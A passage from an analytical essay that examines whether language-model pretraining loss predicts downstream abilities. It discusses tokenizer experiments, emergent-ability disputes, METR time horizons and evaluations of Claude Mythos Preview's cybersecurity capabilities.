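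This study measured the loss on correct answers, not how often a model chose them. On the harder set of school science questions, the Mamba models never did better than chance, yet the formula fitted their losses there just as well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite the study for a stronger claim, that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e^L) and assume it when they use small models' losses to choose between architectures. But the evidence on accuracy comes mainly from Du and colleagues, who did not compare fundamentally different architectures or tokenizers.

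### Irregular trends

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether the score on each task followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks fitted closely. As loss fell, scores on the others got worse, changed direction, jumped late, varied erratically or showed no trend.

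The trends also depended on the text used to measure loss. When the researchers measured loss on C4 text, models trained on the RedPajama corpus reached good scores on a test of questions within a conversation at a higher loss than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used several of the same corpora and tasks. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices.

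The 39 percent figure is mainly evidence about forecasting. If scores on a task rise and then fall as loss improves, two models with equal loss could still have equal scores. A late jump may also fit an S-shaped curve, though not a straight line. The reversals are a bigger problem for the idea that loss is sufficient, and they are consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the curve depends on the training data.

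### Equal loss, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models that had the same loss but differed in downstream performance. They generated artificial text from random grammars and other known sources so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained networks to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum. The downstream tasks were to predict hidden features of the text, such as the grammatical category the generator had used at some position. In most tests, they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal representations.

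They produced equal losses in three ways: by training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, by using larger networks, and by adding a training objective meant to harm downstream performance. For one grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196:

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, 235 million parameters | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm downstream performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
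| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities has a perfect loss but gives the probe the least usable information. Liu and colleagues found that among models with equal loss, those that performed better on tasks were at flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training tends to move towards such minima.

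Du and colleagues reply that these results apply only near the lowest possible loss, which large language models are far from reaching, and only to models that receive further training for a task. Their own tests used only prompts. The point about further training is convincing, because two models that assign the same probabilities to every text will answer every prompt alike, whatever their internal representations. Probes or further training can still reveal differences between them, though, and developers give nearly all models further training before release. The point about loss also still holds, but the margin may be shrinking. Liu and colleagues' normally trained model was within 0.3 percent of the lowest possible loss, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that 5 to 22 percent of the loss is still reducible for one of the best released models.

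### Eighty-five tokenizers

If the tokenizer hardly matters, models that differ only in their tokenizer should rank about the same on bits per byte as on test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo checked this with models that Clara Meister had trained for *TokEval*, using 85 tokenizers. All the models had the same 24 layers and read the same documents in the same order. Because the vocabularies differed, the parameter counts ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion and the number of training tokens from 9.0 to 10.5 billion. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own problems and reference answers. Lower is better, so a useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with the score:

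| Benchmark | Correlation with score | Strongest correlation that noise would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences (BLiMP) | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.30 | 0.66 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | −0.28 | 0.77 |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

Their explanation starts from the number of bits a model needs to encode a correct answer, which is the quantity that bits per byte measures. They split it into three parts:

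1. Format: the cost of giving one of the listed options at all, and not some other text.
2. Decision: the cost of choosing the correct option from the list.
3. Spelling (they call it rendering): the cost of expressing that option in exactly the reference wording.

A multiple-choice score depends only on how a model divides probability among the options, so the loss on the correct answer can fall without the score improving. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10, the three wrong ones 0.10 in total, and all other text 0.80. Its loss on the correct answer is 3.32 bits, of which 2.32 are format loss, from putting only 0.20 on the four options, and 1 is decision loss, from giving the correct option half of that 0.20. If a second model gives the correct option 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.40 in total, its format loss is only 0.32 bits and its decision loss is still 1. Its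 total loss is 2 bits lower, but it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Schaeffer and Koyejo first applied the split to an untrained model that answers MMLU questions in words. With a vocabulary of about 39,000, the loss on the correct answer is about 135 bits on average, with 95.5 from format and 40.0 from decision. Random guessing among four options would give a decision loss of only 2 bits, but this model assigns much more probability to the option with the fewest tokens. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them from format, while accuracy stays at chance.

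They then measured trained models, using 24 of Meister's tokenizers and 14 from another collection. When the models answered MMLU questions in words, each additional bit per byte of total loss came with an average increase in the decision part of only 0.08 bits per byte among Meister's tokenizers and 0.33 in the other collection. The rest of the increase was in the format part. When the models answered with a letter, the decision part made up at least three quarters of the total loss, but it was barely higher for tokenizers with a higher total loss, because every model was at chance.

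The split helps more on some benchmarks than on others. On the easier school science questions, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the total loss on the correct answer and −0.89 with the decision part. On HellaSwag, the total alone already correlated strongly with accuracy, at −0.81. On MMLU, the decision part predicted accuracy no better than the total did (−0.43 against −0.47). For mathematics and programming, nobody can calculate the split exactly, because too many texts count as correct.

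Noise in the scores only partly explains why the correlations are weak. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs of the same set-up, which limits how strong any correlation can be. But every correlation in the table is less than half of what the noise would allow, and the least noisy benchmark, BLiMP, has the weakest correlation.

A narrow range of losses could explain more of the difference between Meister's result and Du and colleagues'. If loss and score have a correlation of −0.95 across a wide range of models, the correlation among models whose losses vary only a tenth as much would be about −0.29, assuming the scatter around the line stays the same. Meister's models have the same layers and were trained on the same text, so they differ far less in loss than Du and colleagues' models did. Training several sizes of model with each tokenizer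 would test this explanation.

Range probably cannot explain everything either, because another loss from the same models predicted performance much better. Bits per byte on unseen text from the training mixture had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the mathematics score. Tomasz Limisiewicz argues that this is the right text to measure loss on, since it gives a good early signal of performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that even the sign of the correlation depends on the text. On multilingual text, tokenizers with higher bits per byte had better scores in grammar and in one of the programming tests.

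Some of the remaining scatter may come from real differences in ability. Meister found that task accuracy correlated with structural features of a tokenizer, such as how it handles digits. Splitting numbers more sensibly could help a model with arithmetic while barely changing its average loss.

This conflicts less with *LLMs on the Line* than it first appears. Mayilvahanan and colleagues followed models through training over a wide range of losses, so a small shift from a new tokenizer hardly shows. They trained their own models with only two tokenizers, and their outcome, the loss on correct answers, includes the loss from predicting the answer's format, which accuracy does not measure. Bits per byte can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one even if it is a poor guide for choosing between tokenizers for the same model. As the trilemma shows, no measure is neutral between tokenizers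 in every respect, but the larger problem here is that the score does not depend on most of what the loss measures.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Equal loss is good evidence of equal ability if two models learned from the same mixture of text with the same tokenizer, and researchers measure their losses on the same unseen text. The architectures should be similar, although the evidence from Mamba suggests that this matters less. The training methods should be ordinary. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a method by Saunshi and colleagues that deepens a network during training and changes how its loss translates into accuracy. Finally, researchers should test the models by prompting them, before either has had further training.

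A developer comparing several sizes of one planned model can meet all these conditions. Outsiders comparing released models usually cannot, because companies use different mixes of data and train their models further on instructions, which can raise exam and mathematics scores.

### Weighted tokens and learned predictors

Weighting tokens unequally is one way to extend the method to models with different training data. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that released models with the same loss per character had quite different scores on MMLU and on a set of reasoning tasks. They replaced the plain average loss with a weighted average, using a language model with a small added layer to assign each token a weight. They alternated between fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts scores from the weighted loss and adjusting the weights to improve the fit. This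 procedure needs only 550 example texts, drawn from the same benchmarks.

Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller models from several companies and predicted the scores of larger ones. They report mean squared errors on the order of 0.001, or typical errors of a few percentage points. But the weights are fitted to the kind of score they are meant to predict, so the weighted loss is not an independent measurement, and a new ability would need new weights. In this respect, the weighted loss is more like the adjusted parameter count of a looped model than like bits per byte.

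In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small network. They trained it to predict how task scores change during training, using 144 public training runs and 66 tasks. The network receives a model's scores from the first 20 percent of its run and the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens, and it predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the curves used the true future losses. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, against 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

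The logistic curves may have done poorly partly because each had to fit models trained on 24 different datasets, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest such a fit would fail. Hu and colleagues also trained versions of their network with less information. A version given only the early scores, and no losses, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. Adding the average loss gave no further benefit, while the separate token probabilities supplied the other 10 percent. So once a run has begun, a model's early scores predict its later scores better than its average loss does. Before the run begins there are no early scores, so the planner still has to rely on the loss. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for writing programs or long solutions.

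## Why abilities that matter for risk can diverge from average loss

A planner who can predict a model's loss may be able to estimate its average exam score. Predicting whether the model can break into a computer network is harder, because that ability can improve greatly while the average loss hardly changes.

### Rare tokens

Suppose 1 token in 10,000 requires a particular skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats. The probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 5 to 61 percent, but the average loss falls by only 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025 nats. On the 2022 curve, a model with Chinchilla's budget would get the same reduction from 0.7 percent more compute. A safety rule based on effective compute would not detect the change either, unless its test text concentrated on the skill. A developer could also remove nearly all text on a dangerous subject from the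 training data with little effect on the loss curve.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) explain why small changes in loss can matter. A model's mistakes all fall in the reducible loss, a small part of the total that roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold. One of their examples is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability when asked who "they" are has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the answer, all of it reducible. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model whose loss keeps falling will tend to stop making such mistakes.

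Arora and Goyal connect average loss to skills by assuming that each piece of text draws on a random combination of skills and that mistakes on comprehension questions closely track the reducible loss. They then derive that models improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. This would explain why models get better at many things at once, but we can infer little from it about a skill that text rarely requires. The skill in the first example accounts for only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of Chinchilla's reducible loss, so the reducible loss could halve whether or not the model learned it.

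### Long chains of steps

Many dangerous tasks take a lot of steps. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. If each step depends on a single token, the loss on that token falls only from 0.105 to 0.010 nats, but the task length at which the model succeeds half the time grows from about 7 steps to 69.

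This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. If the model could detect every mistake and retry a failed step once, its success rate would rise from 90 to 99 percent per step and from 12 to 82 percent on the whole task, with the same weights. Software that lets a model check and redo its work can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in its error rate.

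### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers have reported many "emergent" abilities, where scores stay near zero for small models and then rise sharply at some size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only when all n tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly p^n, which can seem to jump even though p improves smoothly.

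"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the scoring rule, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved steadily. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. Of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced a jump in image-compressing networks. Their error fell smoothly with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability all at once when only images with an error below a cutoff counted.

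Some jumps remain under other scoring rules. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on two exams also appears with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic among the tasks that still show discontinuities. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in published results. Under that formula, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence.

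*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed. On addition problems, the runs fell into separate clusters, some that had learned to add and some that hadn't. The clusters appeared even under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so a scoring threshold can't explain them.

Sudden jumps in ability can still be a concern even if they result from how tests are scored, because real harms may be all-or-nothing. An exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw, either works or fails. If it has 200 tokens that must all be right, a model with a per-token probability of 95 percent succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds 13 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 82 percent. An evaluator who gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would probably see no successes and might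 conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric depends on what people care about, and they do not rule out genuine emergence. Their smooth measures are better for forecasting, but an all-or-nothing score more closely reflects whether a model can cause this kind of harm.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute in five families of models. On a set of difficult science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When the probability of the right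 answer was measured relative to the other listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 percent, and it was lower still for accuracy.

The cause is again how the model divides probability among the options. If the right answer gets 0.4, the model chooses correctly when the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but not when one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, so a continuous measure can remove a jump without making the score predictable. A forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

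### Training after pretraining, tools and longer reasoning

Scaling laws usually predict the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, such as code that runs correctly. They also connect it to tools and let it reason at length before it answers. These steps change what the model can do without changing its pretraining loss.

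The effect is large enough to change trends. Ho and colleagues calculated that extrapolating their capability score from September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the next year. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems before answering.

What a model can do also depends on the software that runs it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) compared two programs for running models as agents on the same tasks, with the same weights. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old program and 78 minutes with the new one. For GPT-4o, it was 9.2 minutes with the old program and 6.0 minutes with the new one. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that better software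 of this kind produced much of the practical progress of 2025.

Later training also improves some abilities more than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Average loss does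 not show this gap between checkable work and judgment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

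These figures compare the model only with the past trend in cybersecurity. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos Preview is in line with general progress, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its cybersecurity skills have crossed a threshold. If so, its cybersecurity skills moved ahead of their trend while its other abilities stayed close to theirs. Epoch AI's comparison does not include pretraining loss, so the loss may also have been ahead of its trend.

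Even within cybersecurity, the model improved unevenly. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but could not tell how much better the model was at finding new ones. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so the increase may reflect spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

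*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it at all. Small gains compounding across steps would produce this pattern, but a new skill at one difficult step could have had the same effect.

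### Whether the claim about abilities is testable

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two versions of the case for scaling. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of training compute. Experiments could refute this, for example by showing that loss stops falling, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting because people care about loss only for its supposed connection with ability. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. This would matter far more, but it can't be refuted unless it specifies which abilities will appear and when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a defender can always say that an even larger one will.

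This is a fair objection to the strong version as they state it, but it does not apply to more specific claims. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 nats applies to named exams, one corpus and one tokenizer, so a model with a loss well below 2.2 that still scored at chance on those exams would count against it. Forecasts with dates can also turn out wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest software tasks models could complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative in March, when the estimated task length had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between models released two and a half months apart.

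Rushing and Gomez-Lavin judge the weak version too harshly. Developers use the law about loss to divide their budgets, and theorists are trying to derive it. Loss also predicts many test scores among models trained on the same data. The law is uninteresting only as evidence about abilities that barely affect average loss.

An argument from 2026 challenges the connection between scaling laws and ability more directly. In 2022 Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully derived scaling laws for a simple model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of random features. As in other derivations of this kind, the power law in the loss comes from the spectrum of the data, which depends only on covariance, or how strongly each pair of variables varies together. One could therefore generate data that has the right covariance but contains no facts, stories or reasoning. A model trained on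 such data would learn nothing useful, even though its loss would fall as the scaling law predicts.

This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from the shape of a loss curve, and Barkeshli and colleagues' work on random walks supports it. But the loss on real text is still informative. Correlations between pairs of words are not enough to predict the result of a long calculation, so a model that predicts such results reliably must have learned more than those correlations.

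### Measuring capability directly

Researchers can also try to measure capability itself and use that in place of loss. Ho and colleagues' capability score comes from the formula

benchmark score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fitting program estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from 1,324 results.

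The zero of this scale is the difficulty of one common-sense test, and that test's slope sets the unit. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but the ratio of their scores is meaningless, as it is for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Differences between scores are meaningful within the statistical model behind the scale, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two.

The capability score does worse than bits per byte on invariance. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, which can change the models' scores even though their answers haven't changed. The score does better on sufficiency for test performance, because it covers models from many companies with different training data. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81 percent of the variance on average. But its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing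 better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. A single number leaves out this kind of specialization, which someone assessing a particular danger needs to know about.

METR's task length has a more familiar unit. METR models the probability that an AI system completes a task as

σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β sets how quickly success declines with length. The system succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. Besides the January comparison, METR (2026) examined the method's assumptions in March, and another note by METR (2026) compared different kinds of task. The horizon turns out to depend heavily on how one measures it:

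| Change | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| New set of tasks and new software | GPT-5 rises from 138 to 214 minutes; an early GPT-4 falls from 5.4 to 3.5 |
| Only tasks that are not public | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 |
| All of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Visual computer use instead of software tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter |

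A model's horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50 percent, can fall when its results improve. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push the 50 percent point towards longer tasks, so fixing those failures can lower the horizon. A water thermometer has a similar defect, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time for the time horizon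 therefore does not mean that capability grows at a constant rate.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure. In people, scores on many reasoning tests correlate, so psychologists think the tests share a common factor. A test may not measure the same thing in a machine. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite reports that gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. They call these scores effectively meaningless, because the models' results don't correlate as one would expect if the test measured general intelligence in them. They add that a model could still have the ability even if the test is bad, just as things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer.

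Agreement between different methods is evidence of construct validity, as it was for Regnault's air thermometers. Ho and colleagues' capability score predicted METR's horizons fairly well for models left out of the fit, explaining 85 percent of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons. This suggests that the two methods measure something in common, since they use different tasks and formulas. But both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and developers train models on such tasks. The methods could therefore agree closely and still provide little information about models' judgment.

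No theory derives either measure the way loss has been derived from the statistics of text. Both can be measured without assuming a scaling law, but METR's horizon depends on how long tasks take people, which is uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. For a specific danger, such as writing exploits, a direct test requires fewer assumptions than loss or a general capability score. But the test's results may not carry over even to a closely related skill, as the difference between exploiting flaws and finding them shows.
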